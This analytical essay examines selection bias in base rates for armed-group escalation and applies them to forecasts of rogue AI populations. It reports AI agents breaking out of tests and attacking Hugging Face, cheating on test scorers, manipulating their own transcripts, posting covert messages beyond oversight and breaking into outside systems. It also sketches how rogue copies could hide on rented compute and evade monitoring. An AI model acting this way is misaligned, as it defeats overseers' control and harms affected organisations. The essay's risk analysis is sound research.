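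The coin toss is the wrong comparison because it assumes that half of all campaigns face an occupation. If nine in ten did, all 16 of 16 campaigns would face one by chance about 19 percent of the time. Pape also counted places where terrorists only believed that foreigners were in control, which makes occupation more common and the result less surprising.

The rejoinder also gives counterexamples. As of 1986, every known suicide attacker since 1980 whose group had been identified belonged to Hezbollah, so the same method would have made Shia extremism look necessary for suicide terrorism. But the Tamil Tigers, a secular group, made their first suicide attack the next year. In 2003, suicide attackers struck a mosque in Quetta and tried to kill Pakistan's president, although no foreign democracy was occupying the country.

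The debate over whether occupation causes suicide attacks lacks comparisons with long occupations that had none. In *Suicide Terrorism*, Kramer notes that Muslims under harsh colonial rule did not turn to suicide bombing, and that Palestinians did so only after Israel had occupied the West Bank and Gaza for decades. Pape's later work listed occupations, but Ashworth and colleagues found large gaps in the list. For example, it included the American occupation of Iraq but not the one in Afghanistan.

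### What escalated groups can show on their own

Researchers can still learn a lot from groups that escalated. Geddes agrees that studies of such cases are ideal for working out how something happened and suggesting possible causes. Collier and Mahoney argue that when almost nothing is known about an outcome, a close study of one or two cases may be more useful than a large comparison by someone who does not yet know what to measure.

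The history of a single group can also rule out a proposed cause. Larson and Lewis used the dates of the cattle raids in Teso to rule one out for the Uganda People's Army (UPA) rebellion, and they didn't need to compare the UPA with failed groups to do so.

Collier and Mahoney warn that studying one case closely does not correct selection bias. A historian might prove that a sponsor's rifles arrived a week before a rebel group took its first town. That is good evidence about one rebellion, but it leaves out the groups that received rifles and collapsed anyway.

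Claims about necessary conditions are the easiest to test with escalated groups alone, because one exception disproves them. For example, the 91 unsponsored pairs in Rubin and Malone's data disprove the claim that no group can reach civil war without a foreign sponsor. Proving that a condition is necessary is much harder. Even if 16 out of 16 cases meet it, the true share that do not could be as high as 17 percent, by the reasoning behind the rule of three.

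A condition can also be necessary for escalation but do little to help an analyst narrow down which groups might escalate. Suppose 10 of 1,000 groups escalated, and all 10 had a safe place to train. If only 200 of the 1,000 had one, an analyst can set aside the other 800, and the escalation rate among the remaining groups is 5 percent instead of 1 percent. If 950 had one, the rate barely changes. To tell these cases apart, the analyst has to find out how many of the failed groups had a safe place to train.

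Researchers who want to study only a few groups can choose them by a suspected cause instead of by the outcome, as Collier and Mahoney suggest. Unlike a study of ten famous insurgencies, a study of ten groups with foreign sponsors might well include some that failed, as the Abu Nidal Organization did.

### Matched pairs

In a matched pair, a researcher compares a group that escalated with a failed group that was similar in most other ways. Larson and Lewis compared the UPA, which became viable, with Fight Obote Back Again (FOBA), which did not. Both started in eastern Uganda in 1987. Their areas were similar in terrain, wealth, distance from the border, traditional leadership, state capacity and representation in the national government. The main difference was that the UPA's area had one dominant ethnic group and FOBA's had several.

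Merriman objects that FOBA was fighting to bring back Milton Obote, a deposed president, which must have affected how local people saw the group. Some villagers may have informed on FOBA because they did not want Obote back. With only one pair of groups to compare, a researcher cannot separate this explanation from the ethnic one.

The outcome of one pair is weak evidence. Even if ethnic make-up had no effect, the viable group would come from the less diverse area about half the time. Ten pairs could provide stronger evidence, because chance alone would produce the expected result in nine or more of them only about 1 percent of the time. The UPA and FOBA are useful mainly because Lewis could ask people in both areas what they had heard and whom they had told.

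Researchers also need to choose the pairs fairly. Gisselquist notes in *Paired Comparison and Theory Development* that political scientists often pick cases for practical reasons and construct the comparison afterwards. A researcher who already knows how each group ended can choose the pair that best fits the theory, even without meaning to. It is safer to match groups using only what was known in their first months and look up the outcomes later.

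### Sampling the failures

Escalation is rare, so researching every failure in detail can take most of a project's time and add little. Medical researchers who study rare diseases have the same problem and often use a case-control design. They study all the patients they can find and a random sample of people without the disease. Ashworth and colleagues recommend methods by Gary King and Langche Zeng that adapt this design to political science. These methods combine the sample with outside information about how common the outcome is.

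Rubin and Malone's figures can illustrate this because the right answer is already known. Suppose a researcher can study all 260 pairs that escalated but only 260 of the 1,014 failures. A random sample of the failures should contain about 41 with sponsors and 219 without. Each sampled failure represents 3.9 failures in the full set (1,014 ÷ 260), so the correction multiplies both counts by 3.9.

| | Escalated | Failures in sample | Apparent rate | Failures × 3.9 | Corrected rate |
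|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign sponsor | 169 | 41 | 80% | 160 | 51% |
| No foreign sponsor | 91 | 219 | 29% | 854 | 10% |

The apparent rates are far too high because the researcher deliberately left out most of the failures. The corrected rates are within a percentage point of those in the full data. The correction is the same as the earlier one for failures missing from a dataset, except that the researcher chose how many to leave out and so knows the coverage exactly.

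The odds ratio needs no correction. It is the odds of escalation with a sponsor divided by the odds without one, and multiplying all the failures by 3.9 divides both odds by 3.9. The ratio is 9.9 in the sample and 10.0 in the full data. The estimated effects in a logistic regression, the kind of model that Rubin and Malone used, also need no correction. The researcher only subtracts 1.36, the natural logarithm of 3.9, from the model's constant term.

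The smaller sample makes the estimate somewhat less precise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 6.5 to 15, compared with 7.4 to 13.6 in the full data. But the researcher has 754 fewer failures to investigate, and can use the time saved to find out when each sponsor arrived. With those dates, the researcher could deal with the timing problem by matching each group that escalated to failed groups that had been active for equally long without escalating, and counting only the support each had received by then.

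The corrected rates still depend on the true number of failures. If the full list contains only half of them, each sampled failure represents 7.8 real ones, and the rates fall to 35 percent for groups with a sponsor and 5 percent for groups without one. The odds ratio stays at 9.9 only if the missing failures had sponsors as often as the recorded ones.

Failed groups without a foreign sponsor are probably easier to miss, because a foreign government's support leaves traces in intelligence files and newspapers. If all of the 1,014 missing failures were unsponsored, the true odds ratio would be about 22. Reweighting the recorded failures cannot correct this bias, because the missing groups had no chance of entering the sample.

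## Checking which cases a comparison with rogue AI rests on

Leaving out failures distorts an essay even more than a dataset, because an essay may rest on two or three examples. Most comparisons between rogue AI and older threats rest on about that many. Writers use these comparisons to support or dismiss the claim that a rogue AI population could grow from a nuisance into a catastrophe.

### METR's threat model

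METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, set out a detailed four-stage version of the claim in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). First, a model gets out of its developer's control because somebody releases it, steals it or fails to contain it. Second, its copies earn money, obtain computing power and run more copies. Third, the population of copies becomes large and survives attempts to shut it down. Finally, the copies use their numbers to do severe harm.

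METR found no decisive barrier to a rogue AI population becoming large, but a barrier is decisive only if it stops every such population. Uganda's rebel groups faced no decisive barrier either, since four became viable, yet the other twelve failed. METR's finding is therefore consistent with a failure rate of 75 percent, as in Uganda, or even 99 percent.

The authors disagreed about whether relatively weak agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) would get that far. The answer affects which failures an analyst should count. If weak agents cannot grow, a hundred failed outbreaks among them would provide little evidence about a strong agent.

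METR's more recent work is largely about what agents do inside AI companies. METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, and wants companies to log them systematically. In another report, covered in 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, it examined whether agents could start "rogue deployments", unauthorised copies that run on a company's own computers. METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest test tasks.

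The most serious incident so far came in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ajeya Cotra helped investigate it for METR. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), written in a personal capacity, Cotra expected leading agents to be able to set up a lasting rogue deployment within six months, or by about the end of February 2027. Such a deployment could then bring in newer models, weaken the AI developer's monitoring and gradually take control of its AI development.

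A population of rogue AIs inside a company would not need to earn money or find its own computers. The closest parallel among armed groups is a mutiny by part of an army, such as the Rapid Support Forces' rebellion in Sudan, so the escalation rate for groups that start small would be the wrong one to use.

### A forecast of 100,000 rogue instances

The online scenario *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* branches off from *AI 2027*, a widely read story about a race to build superhuman AI. In the scenario, a developer releases a capable model in mid-2026, and anyone can download it. Some people run it carelessly, while others deliberately send out copies with money and instructions to multiply. About 100,000 instances are running by November 2026, and about a million in early 2027.

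| Main goal in November 2026 | Share | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| Earning money | 70% | 70,000 |
| Cyberwarfare, mostly with resources from states | 20% | 20,000 |
| Various other goals | 7% | 7,000 |
| Destruction | 3% | 3,000 |

No such population was publicly known by early December 2026. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) separates four kinds of incident that news reports often mix up. By October, agents had done two of these, breaking into other people's systems and breaking out of their own. The other two, escaping fully and infiltrating a company from inside, were still hypothetical.

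The Hugging Face attack happened at about the time of the scenario's first wave, but in a different way. The agents were internal, unreleased OpenAI models in a test. Cotra reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and that 700 of them took part in the attack. Even 1,200 is only 1.2 percent of the forecast for November. The agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, not to build a population that could pay for itself, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

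It is unlikely that 100,000 instances could be running without anyone noticing, because the scenario also includes consequences that would be hard to hide. Many of the copies that earn money break the law, the public briefly panics, and governments set up teams to track rogue AIs. In the real world, public warnings in the autumn were still about the future. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that AI could take over the internet in six to twelve months. At the end of October, *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) described Anthropic as expecting self-replicating AI soon. A few dozen copies on rented computers could still have escaped attention.

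The missed forecast is only weak evidence against the idea that rogue populations can grow, because a small change in when exponential growth starts can greatly change the population on a given date. Suppose a single copy had started in mid-June and grown steadily to 100,000 by mid-November, doubling about every nine days. If it had started two months later, there would have been only about 1,000 copies by mid-November. The forecast may therefore have been wrong about the starting date and right about the growth. However, nobody has yet observed that growth outside an experiment, so the forecast's supporters cannot cite it as evidence either.

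In *What if Agent-4 breaks out*, which compares several stories of this kind, the scenario's own author describes the first wave of rogue AIs, in 2026, as too weak to matter much. The author also expected the population to stop at a few million, because the later, more capable model needs so much computing power. The danger in this story comes from stronger models that escape later, so a count of instances would be a poor measure of how close the world was to catastrophe.

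An analyst should not count the 100,000 instances as 100,000 groups in the denominator. If each had a 6.1 percent chance of reaching 1,000 battle deaths in a year, the rate from Rubin and Malone's figures, the analyst would predict 6,100 wars. The forecast also counts only instances that are running. In the scenario, governments shut down many of the most harmful copies, but without a total for those, nobody can calculate what share survived. Yearly gang counts have the same limitation.

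### What the AI incident records miss

Published counts of real incidents already differ almost as much as the counts of Mexican criminal groups. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) listed three major cases of agents evading containment as of 9 September. Ten days later, Azhar's *AI doesn’t need a mind to run amok* (2026) noted that OpenAI alone had identified six incidents besides the Hugging Face attack. Coleman's *AI Agents Already Escaped Their Cages* (2026), from a personal newsletter, says that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging more than 80 losses of control during tests, only 27 of which the company had disclosed.

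If the allegation is correct, the public record covers at most about a third of OpenAI's cases. Suppose there were exactly 80 cases, two of them serious, and the company disclosed both. An outsider would calculate that 2 of 27 public cases became serious, or 7 percent, when the true share was 2.5 percent.

AI records can also miss cases that did escalate. A rebel army that fights a war cannot stay out of the news, but a rogue AI population might become large precisely because nobody noticed it. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that methods for detecting a loss of control have fallen behind what AI can do. Missing these cases makes the apparent rate of escalation too low, which counteracts the upward bias from missing failures. Without some idea of how many cases of each kind are missing, an analyst can't tell whether the recorded rate is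 too high or too low.

The Hugging Face investigation shows how much a search of detailed logs can recover. The agents' main message board collected over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. The investigators also found three other boards on the same software service, including one that agents had set up five hours before the main one and that never became as popular. Agents also communicated in at least two other places on the open internet. A journalist who wrote only about the main board would give the impression that such boards grow quickly.

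Four boards are far too few to estimate a general rate, and all of them came from the same incident. The logs were also incomplete, the investigation covered only 7 to 13 July, and some agents had tried to manipulate their own transcripts.

First reports can also be wrong about why the agents acted, just as officials mistook rebels for bandits. The agents had already worked out a general way to obtain the test's answers, but early coverage described them as stealing the solutions, and Cotra believed this too before seeing the evidence. An analyst who classified incidents by motive from the first news reports would have misclassified this one.

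Techdirt objects to the word "rogue" as a humanising term that hides the important issues. The objection is reasonable if the word suggests that agents rebelled. An analyst can avoid the problem by classifying incidents by whether agents left their test environment, whether they ran on computers nobody had given them, and whether they continued after their developer tried to stop them.

### Comparisons with worms, species and insurgents

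Few published comparisons with rogue AI name a particular insurgency, gang or pirate crew. Writers in 2026 more often drew examples from malware or biology, and most started with something that had already spread.

Azhar begins with the Morris worm, a self-copying program that a graduate student released in 1988. An online forum discussion, *Algorithmic perfection*, compares a small rogue model to ILOVEYOU, a worm that spread by email in 2000. *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species* (Perrigo, 2026) draws on ecology. *Infinite Potential*, by the RAND researchers Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), describes an exercise called "Robot Insurgency", in which participants played senior US officials advising the president.

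| Compared with | Source | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | Azhar | A worm that infected about a tenth of the internet |
| ILOVEYOU | *Algorithmic perfection* | A worm famous for how far it spread |
| Invasive species | Perrigo | Species that have spread outside their native range |
| Insurgency | Smith and colleagues | A massive cyberattack already under way |

In two of these comparisons, the name selects on the outcome. Biologists call a species invasive only after it has spread, so the term excludes introduced species that died out. People rarely call a group of a few armed men an insurgency, so that term excludes most groups that stayed small. Someone who asks "what if rogue AI is like an invasive species?" has therefore assumed that it will spread. A comparison with all introduced species would leave that question open.

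RAND's exercise had participants respond to the attack first, then told them about a week later in game time that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it. Starting with an attack makes sense for the exercise's purpose, because officials need to practise for a crisis even if it is improbable, and they would learn little from an exercise in which the agents ran out of money on the second day. But all four runs assumed that the agents had got as far as an attack, so they are not evidence of how often an outbreak would get that far.

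The same test applies to Cotra's remark that the July attack felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. The remark is a judgement of the incident's severity and does not imply that the probability of a takeover is above 50 percent. To estimate that probability, a researcher would need to list incidents as serious as the July attack and follow all of them.

### Redoing an argument with its failures

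One argument for taking the threat of rogue AI seriously uses armed groups as a comparison. Governments have found it very hard to eliminate insurgent groups and hacker networks completely, even after spending heavily, so they might also struggle to shut down a rogue AI population of roughly human ability.

The insurgents most people can name were hard to eliminate, even for governments that spent heavily on fighting them. But governments spend heavily on a group only after it has lasted long enough to worry them, so these cases leave out the groups that a few police officers broke up within a month. The datasets from earlier sections include many of those groups.

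| Population | Outcome | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel groups that formed in Uganda from 1986 | Never held a base there for more than one or two months | 12 of 16 (75%) |
| Pairs in the Armed Groups Dataset | Never passed 25 battle deaths in a year | 1,014 of 1,274 (80%) |
| Terrorist groups in Jones and Libicki's list | Had ended by 2006 | 404 of 648 (62%) |
| Names in Miller's list from the Global Terrorism Database | Lasted a year or less | 71% |

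Once the groups that failed are included, the argument supports a narrower conclusion. A group will probably be hard to destroy if it has already survived a serious attempt to destroy it, but new groups usually end early or wage campaigns that stay small. The argument also doesn't show how much harm a group will do. The Oromo Liberation Front fought for decades, but its war killed relatively few people. A population of rogue AIs could likewise be impossible to remove completely and still be only a nuisance.

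Critics of the threat model can make the opposite mistake. An essay might list ten groups that the authorities crushed and conclude that rogue AI would be crushed too. In the Armed Groups Dataset, 6.1 percent of pairs passed 1,000 battle deaths in a year, so even ten pairs drawn at random would have a 53 percent chance of including none of these large wars. With 50 random pairs, the chance falls to about 4 percent.

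A high failure rate is also less comforting if there are many attempts. If each rogue AI outbreak had a 90 percent chance of collapsing and 20 started independently, the chance that at least one survived would be 88 percent. The critic who cites ten crushed groups may be right about the typical outbreak but still underestimate the combined risk.

The Islamic State could appear in either essay, depending on the date. In 2010, American and Iraqi forces killed the two top leaders of the organisation that later took that name, and an analyst might have added it to a list of defeated groups. Four years later the group captured Mosul, one of Iraq's largest cities. By the end of March 2019 it had lost its last territory in Syria. The case shows that a group can recover from near-defeat, but not how often this happens.

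The Medellín cartel is an equally awkward example for the comparison. It used bombings and assassinations to fight the extradition of traffickers to the United States, and Colombia banned the extradition of its citizens in its 1991 constitution. Police killed its leader, Pablo Escobar, in 1993, and the cartel fell apart. Citing only these two organisations produces a sample in which every group seriously challenged a state. Neither group defeated a government, so even this sample does not support the claim that small groups grow until they take over.

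### Worms and botnets

Computer worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) and botnets (networks of hijacked computers under one controller) resemble a self-copying AI more closely than rebels do, because they spread through computers. Bonifacic's article describes the threat from self-replicating AI as less novel than it seems, and malware is the obvious place to look for precedents.

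Robert Tappan Morris released his worm on the evening of 2 November 1988. Azhar reports that within a day it infected about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet at the time, and that many collapsed under the load. Some institutions disconnected themselves for days. Few programs have ever reached so large a share of the internet, but 6,000 machines would be a small botnet today. An analyst has to choose between share of the internet and number of machines before deciding which worms "grew large".

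The denominator is harder to find. By about 2000, antivirus companies knew of tens of thousands of viruses, but the WildList, where specialists recorded viruses that were infecting ordinary users, had only a few hundred. This suggests that very roughly 1 percent were spreading at any one time. The rate may be too low for programs that someone seriously tried to spread, because many viruses were never released and their authors only sent them to antivirus companies. A virus could also get onto the list after infecting far fewer computers than the Morris worm did.

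Counting malware families raises the same problems as counting gangs. Security companies often give one program several names, which inflates the total. In 2016, one of the creators of Mirai, a botnet of hijacked cameras and routers, published its code, and other criminals used it to build more botnets. An analyst could count the resulting botnets as one family or as dozens of separate groups.

Lifespans are also difficult to measure, because malware can stay active after its creators have gone. Conficker, a worm that appeared in 2008, infected millions of Windows computers and was still on hundreds of thousands a decade later. It was a huge success by size and persistence, but its operators did relatively little with it, and it caused far less harm than its reach made possible. An analyst should therefore record size, lifespan and damage separately.

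Security records also have a survivorship bias. Nobody has a reason to report a worm that crashes on its second computer, and companies mostly see what happens on their own customers' machines. Researchers also prefer to write about programs that are large or new. Malware that causes no trouble may spread widely before anyone looks for it. The Morris worm, by contrast, was easy to notice because it overloaded the computers it infected.

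These gaps can partly cancel out. Suppose people release 1,000 worms, of which 980 fail, 10 spread widely and cause obvious damage, and 10 spread widely but quietly, so the true share that spread widely is 2 percent. Suppose also that the records contain all 10 damaging worms but only one of the quiet ones.

| Share of failures on record | Worms on record | Recorded as spreading widely | Apparent rate |
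|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109 | 11 | 10.1% |
| 50% | 501 | 11 | 2.2% |
| 100% | 991 | 11 | 1.1% |

In the middle row, the rate is almost correct because two large errors happen to offset each other. In the last row, the apparent rate is too low because the records contain every failure but not every success. Finding more failures improves an estimate for rebel groups, since a war is hard to miss. For malware, and perhaps for rogue AI, researchers also have to look for successes that nobody noticed.

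Some experts doubt that worms are a suitable comparison. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Watkins, a cybersecurity specialist, says that copying a full language model is very different from copying a small worm because the model can take up hundreds of gigabytes, and moving it around a monitored company network would probably attract attention. At 100 megabits per second, 500 gigabytes would take about 11 hours to transfer, and the copy would then need powerful hardware to run.

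Smaller models weaken this objection. Scientific American describes a prototype worm that researchers built around a freely available AI model and kept in an isolated virtual environment. Unlike a traditional worm, it did not depend on a single weakness, so fixing one flaw might not stop it. *Algorithmic perfection* suggests that a model with 7 to 70 billion parameters could spread across the internet, but hopes that models of that size will lack the skills to sustain themselves. The fastest-spreading worms were small programs that did not need such skills. Their record is therefore better evidence of how far a small AI model could spread than of whether a large one could earn money, keep itself running and do more harm over time.

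## Deciding how far historical rates apply to rogue AI populations

A small rogue AI population resembles a computer worm because it copies itself, a new rebel group because governments would try to destroy it, and a street gang if it seeks only money. Each comparison gives a different rate of escalation. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the reference class problem. A reference class is the set of past cases whose base rate an analyst applies to a new case.

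Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, explains that the probability of an event can change with how we classify it. A 50-year-old smoker who runs marathons belongs to three groups with different death rates. Hájek argues that this is a problem for every theory of probability specific enough to guide decisions, although many philosophers saw it as a flaw only in theories that define probability as a frequency. He proposes treating every probability as conditional on a description, so "six percent" is incomplete without "given that this is a group in Malone's dataset." This removes the contradiction between the rates, but an official still has to decide which one to act on.

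AI companies' own records add another class. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests in which its model Claude could have reached the internet (Fortune, 2026). The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports six affected runs, across three incidents in which Claude got into outside organisations' real systems.

| Reference class | Outcome | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel groups that formed in Uganda from 1986 | Became viable | 25% |
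| Pairs in the Armed Groups Dataset | 1,000 battle deaths in a year | 6.1% |
| Criminal groups in Mexico, Haiti and greater Medellín, with Haiti's coalition counted once | Seriously challenged the state | 0.9% |
| Computer viruses known by about 2000 | Spreading among ordinary users | Very roughly 1% |
| Anthropic's test runs with possible internet access | Part of a break-in at a real organisation | 0.004% |

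The highest rate is almost 6,000 times the lowest, partly because the outcomes differ so much. An analyst can't easily avoid choosing among these rates by using only very similar cases, because there are fewer of them. There are no known cases of the most similar kind, AI populations that have fully escaped human control.

### The dispute over the "outside view"

Forecasters often call starting from a base rate "taking the outside view". The psychologist Daniel Kahneman gave an example of why it can help. He was on a team that expected to finish writing a school curriculum in 18 to 30 months. One member, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40 percent of similar teams had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team finished eight years later. The expert had known the base rate but had still made the same optimistic forecast as everyone else.

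A detailed story about how rogue AI copies would earn money and hide can make their success seem likely, and one about how companies would catch them can make their failure seem certain. A base rate at least shows how often earlier groups with plausible plans made any progress.

In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), the AI forecaster Kokotajlo recommends that people stop using the term. Kokotajlo had earlier studied the research on forecasting tournaments and urged others to take the outside view far more often. But people had begun to use the term for many other things, such as extending a trend, deferring to experts or distrusting any idea that sounds like science fiction. Kokotajlo guessed that only about 20 percent of uses involved a reference class, so hunches were gaining credibility from the good track record of base rates.

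Kokotajlo does not object to reference classes themselves. The essay quotes someone who argued that forecasters must rely on the outside view because no one has seen advanced AI take off. Kokotajlo replies that this is backwards, since base rates work best when there are many past cases.

One reviewer of the essay objected that people misuse the word "truth" too, and said that remembering to take the outside view had often made the reviewer's own beliefs more accurate. Another reader kept both terms, using "outside" for arguments from patterns and "inside" for arguments from mechanisms. The reviewer's milder advice was to ask people what they mean by "outside view", which Kokotajlo called very sensible while standing by the stronger version.

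This dispute is mostly about a word, and an analyst can avoid it by naming the class, the count and the outcome. Kokotajlo's distinction between a reference class and an analogy, which can rest on fewer cases and looser similarities, is more important here. The Armed Groups Dataset is a reference class for a new rebel group. It is only an analogy for a rogue AI population, even with 1,274 pairs, because the size of the sample doesn't affect how similar rebels are to software.

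### Copying, detection and shared weights

A rebel leader has to find, train and arm each recruit, and any recruit might inform on the group. A copy of an AI model starts with all the skills of the original. It is fairly certain that this difference raises the estimated rate of escalation for rogue AI populations, but the size of the increase is uncertain because every copy needs hardware.

Suppose each copy costs $10,000 a month to run and the population spends everything it earns on running copies. If each copy earns $20,000 a month, one copy becomes 100,000 in about 17 months. If each earns $11,000, the same growth takes ten years, and if each earns $9,000, the population shrinks. Copies that steal computing power don't pay for it, but they have to keep its owners from noticing.

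Rogue copies would depend on the inattention of computer owners, much as Lewis's rebels depended on the silence of villagers. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, an AI risk nonprofit, thinks the copies could easily escape notice. In ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), he describes an AI system that rents computers from a cloud company and pays its bills, or runs at the expense of customers who do not know it is there, so that nobody has a reason to turn it off.

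Large models would be harder to hide than small ones. A model with 10 trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 5 terabytes, so it needs about eight servers with 640 gigabytes of memory each. A cloud company that rents out these servers has an account, a payment record and network logs for them.

The evidence on whether anyone checks such records is mixed. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught all of them. But companies do not always monitor. In a letter published by Capitol Releases (2026), a US senator asked OpenAI how it had failed to notice nearly 20,000 covert messages that its agents posted on public websites over several weeks. Replacing informers with cloud companies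 could therefore raise or lower the estimate.

Copies that share weights also share weaknesses. If a security company learns to recognise one copy, it may be able to find them all, and if one copy discovers a way to avoid detection, the rest can use it. Shared conditions like this don't change the average success rate, but they make both total failure and widespread success more likely. Sharing weights almost certainly has this effect, but its strength is unknown. About four in ten of the OpenAI agents that communicated during the Hugging Face incident did not join the attack, so even closely related agents can behave differently.

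Governments have often beaten armed groups by turning members against each other, as when one of Zheng Yi Sao's fleets surrendered and the rest soon followed. Shared weights might also give AI copies less reason to defect, which would raise the estimate somewhat. This is a guess, because nobody has seen such a population under pressure.

### Rising abilities and the lack of territory

Researchers can pool rebel groups from 1975 and 2005 because people did not become much more capable in between. AI agents are becoming much more capable, so records of their failures go out of date quickly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside four leading companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust. It projected that the robustness of such deployments would rise substantially within months.

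Suppose the chance that an outbreak escalates starts at 0.5 percent and doubles every six months. After two years, an analyst who pooled the four half-years, with equal numbers of outbreaks in each, would estimate a 1.9 percent chance, but the chance for the next outbreak would be 8 percent. Rising AI ability clearly raises the estimate if defences stay the same. But defenders also get better AI, so the net effect is much less certain.

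Most rungs on the escalation ladder do not fit a rogue AI population with no territory and no people to govern. It cannot tax a district or draft its young men, though soldiers also cannot besiege it. An analyst has to replace "holds territory" with something measurable, such as whether the population has run for three months on computers it obtained on its own.

The death thresholds are also misleading because rebels killed by the army count towards them, but deleting a copy of an AI model kills nobody. A rogue population could fight governments for years, cost them billions of dollars and never reach the lowest threshold. This makes the estimate much lower if the outcome is deaths, unless the copies attack hospitals, power grids or other systems that keep people alive. It does not lower an estimate of financial damage.

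### What happens when suppression comes late

Historical rates reflect what governments did to stop the groups. Twelve of Uganda's sixteen rebel groups failed while an army was hunting them, and most criminal groups stayed small where police could arrest their members. Governments seldom leave a known rebel group alone for long, so these rates give little idea of how often small groups would fail if nobody intervened.

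If the authorities have a 20 percent chance of destroying a rogue AI population each month, it has a 7 percent chance of surviving for a year. If they do not notice it for the first six months, that chance rises to 26 percent. A population that doubled every month would also be 64 times as large by then, which might make it harder to destroy.

Companies have already been slow to find some incidents. According to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), the break-ins by Claude took place between April and July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company found them in a review of old transcripts, which began after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. The earliest break-in had probably gone unrecognised for about three months.

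Some security experts think these cases reveal more about the defences than about the agents. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told the Associated Press that the security of OpenAI's test environments was "extremely lax". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne called the Hugging Face attack negligence. If they are right, the attack is evidence of what agents do when suppression is weak, but little evidence that agents could survive a serious effort to shut them down. The attack is still worrying because weak suppression may be common.

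### A worked estimate

The following calculation shows how an analyst could combine these points. It estimates the chance that, if ten rogue AI populations started in one year, at least one would eventually cause 1,000 deaths in a single year. It takes the ten outbreaks as given, so it leaves out the chance that copies escape, which is the first stage of METR's threat model.

The reference class is the Armed Groups Dataset, chosen because it includes many groups that failed. Its measured rate for this level of escalation is 6.1 percent. If it records only half of the pairs that never passed 25 battle deaths, the corrected rate is 3.4 percent. Other reference classes would give rates from 0.9 percent for criminal groups to about 10 percent for African rebels (32 percent reach 25 deaths, and perhaps 30 percent of those go on to 1,000). Both rates are within a factor of four of the corrected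 rate.

Ten independent groups at 3.4 percent each would have a 29 percent chance of producing at least one escalation. AI populations might share weights, so their outcomes might not be independent. If ten of them count as only three independent groups, the chance falls to 10 percent.

All the adjustments for AI are assumptions. Copying doubles the rate, rising abilities double it again, and the change in detection and suppression does not affect it. The lack of territory and battles cuts it by 90 percent. Together, these adjustments multiply the rate by 0.4, to 1.4 percent per outbreak, and the chance of at least one escalation among the ten becomes about 4 percent.

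Each row of the table varies one step and keeps the others at their middle values. Every number in the second and third columns is an assumption except the 6.1 percent.

| Step | Middle value | Range tried | Final chance over that range | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference class | 6.1% (measured) | 4 times lower to 4 times higher | 1–16% | 21% |
| Coverage of failures | 50% | 25% to 100% | 2–7% | 4% |
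| Dependence | Worth 3 independent attempts | 1 to 10 | 1–13% | 15% |
| Copying | × 2 | × 1 to × 4 | 2–8% | 5% |
| Detection and suppression | × 1 | × 0.25 to × 4 | 1–16% | 21% |
| Rising abilities | × 2 | × 1 to × 4 | 2–8% | 5% |
| No territory, few battles | × 0.1 | × 0.02 to × 0.5 | 1–19% | 28% |

Each range's share is the squared logarithm of the ratio of its highest value to its lowest, divided by the sum of these squares for all the ranges. The shares add up to 99 because of rounding. If the errors in the steps are independent, the combined range is about a factor of 20 either way, from 0.2 percent to slightly more than half.

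The estimate is too wide to use as a forecast, but it shows where people disagree. About three-quarters of the uncertainty comes from dependence and the four adjustments, and data about armed groups have little bearing on these. Someone who expects rogue agents to attack power grids might drop the reduction for lack of territory and battles, which would raise the estimate from 4 percent to 36 percent without changing any historical figure.

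### Catastrophes that leave nobody to record them

No dataset of armed groups could include one that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to compile it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes people underestimate the risk of extreme catastrophes. "Anthropic shadow" is their term for the part of history that no observer could look back on.

Their simplest example is a huge volcanic eruption with a 50 percent chance of happening in a given period and a 10 percent chance that humanity survives it. Imagine 1,000 planets like ours. On 500 of them there is no eruption. On the other 500 there is one, and people survive on only 50. Of the 550 planets that still have people, 50 have an eruption in their past, or 9 percent. The true chance was 50 percent, or 5.5 times as high. In general, if P is the chance of the catastrophe and Q the chance of surviving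 it,

true chance ÷ share of surviving planets with a catastrophe in their past = (1 − P + PQ) ÷ Q

As Q approaches zero, this ratio grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates based on history for events that would certainly kill everyone. They suggest the effect may be visible in Earth's record of impact craters, which has few large recent ones. In the forum discussion *Anthropic shadow, or the dark dusk of disaster*, a participant made a new plot of crater data and found even less sign of a shadow than in the original plot.

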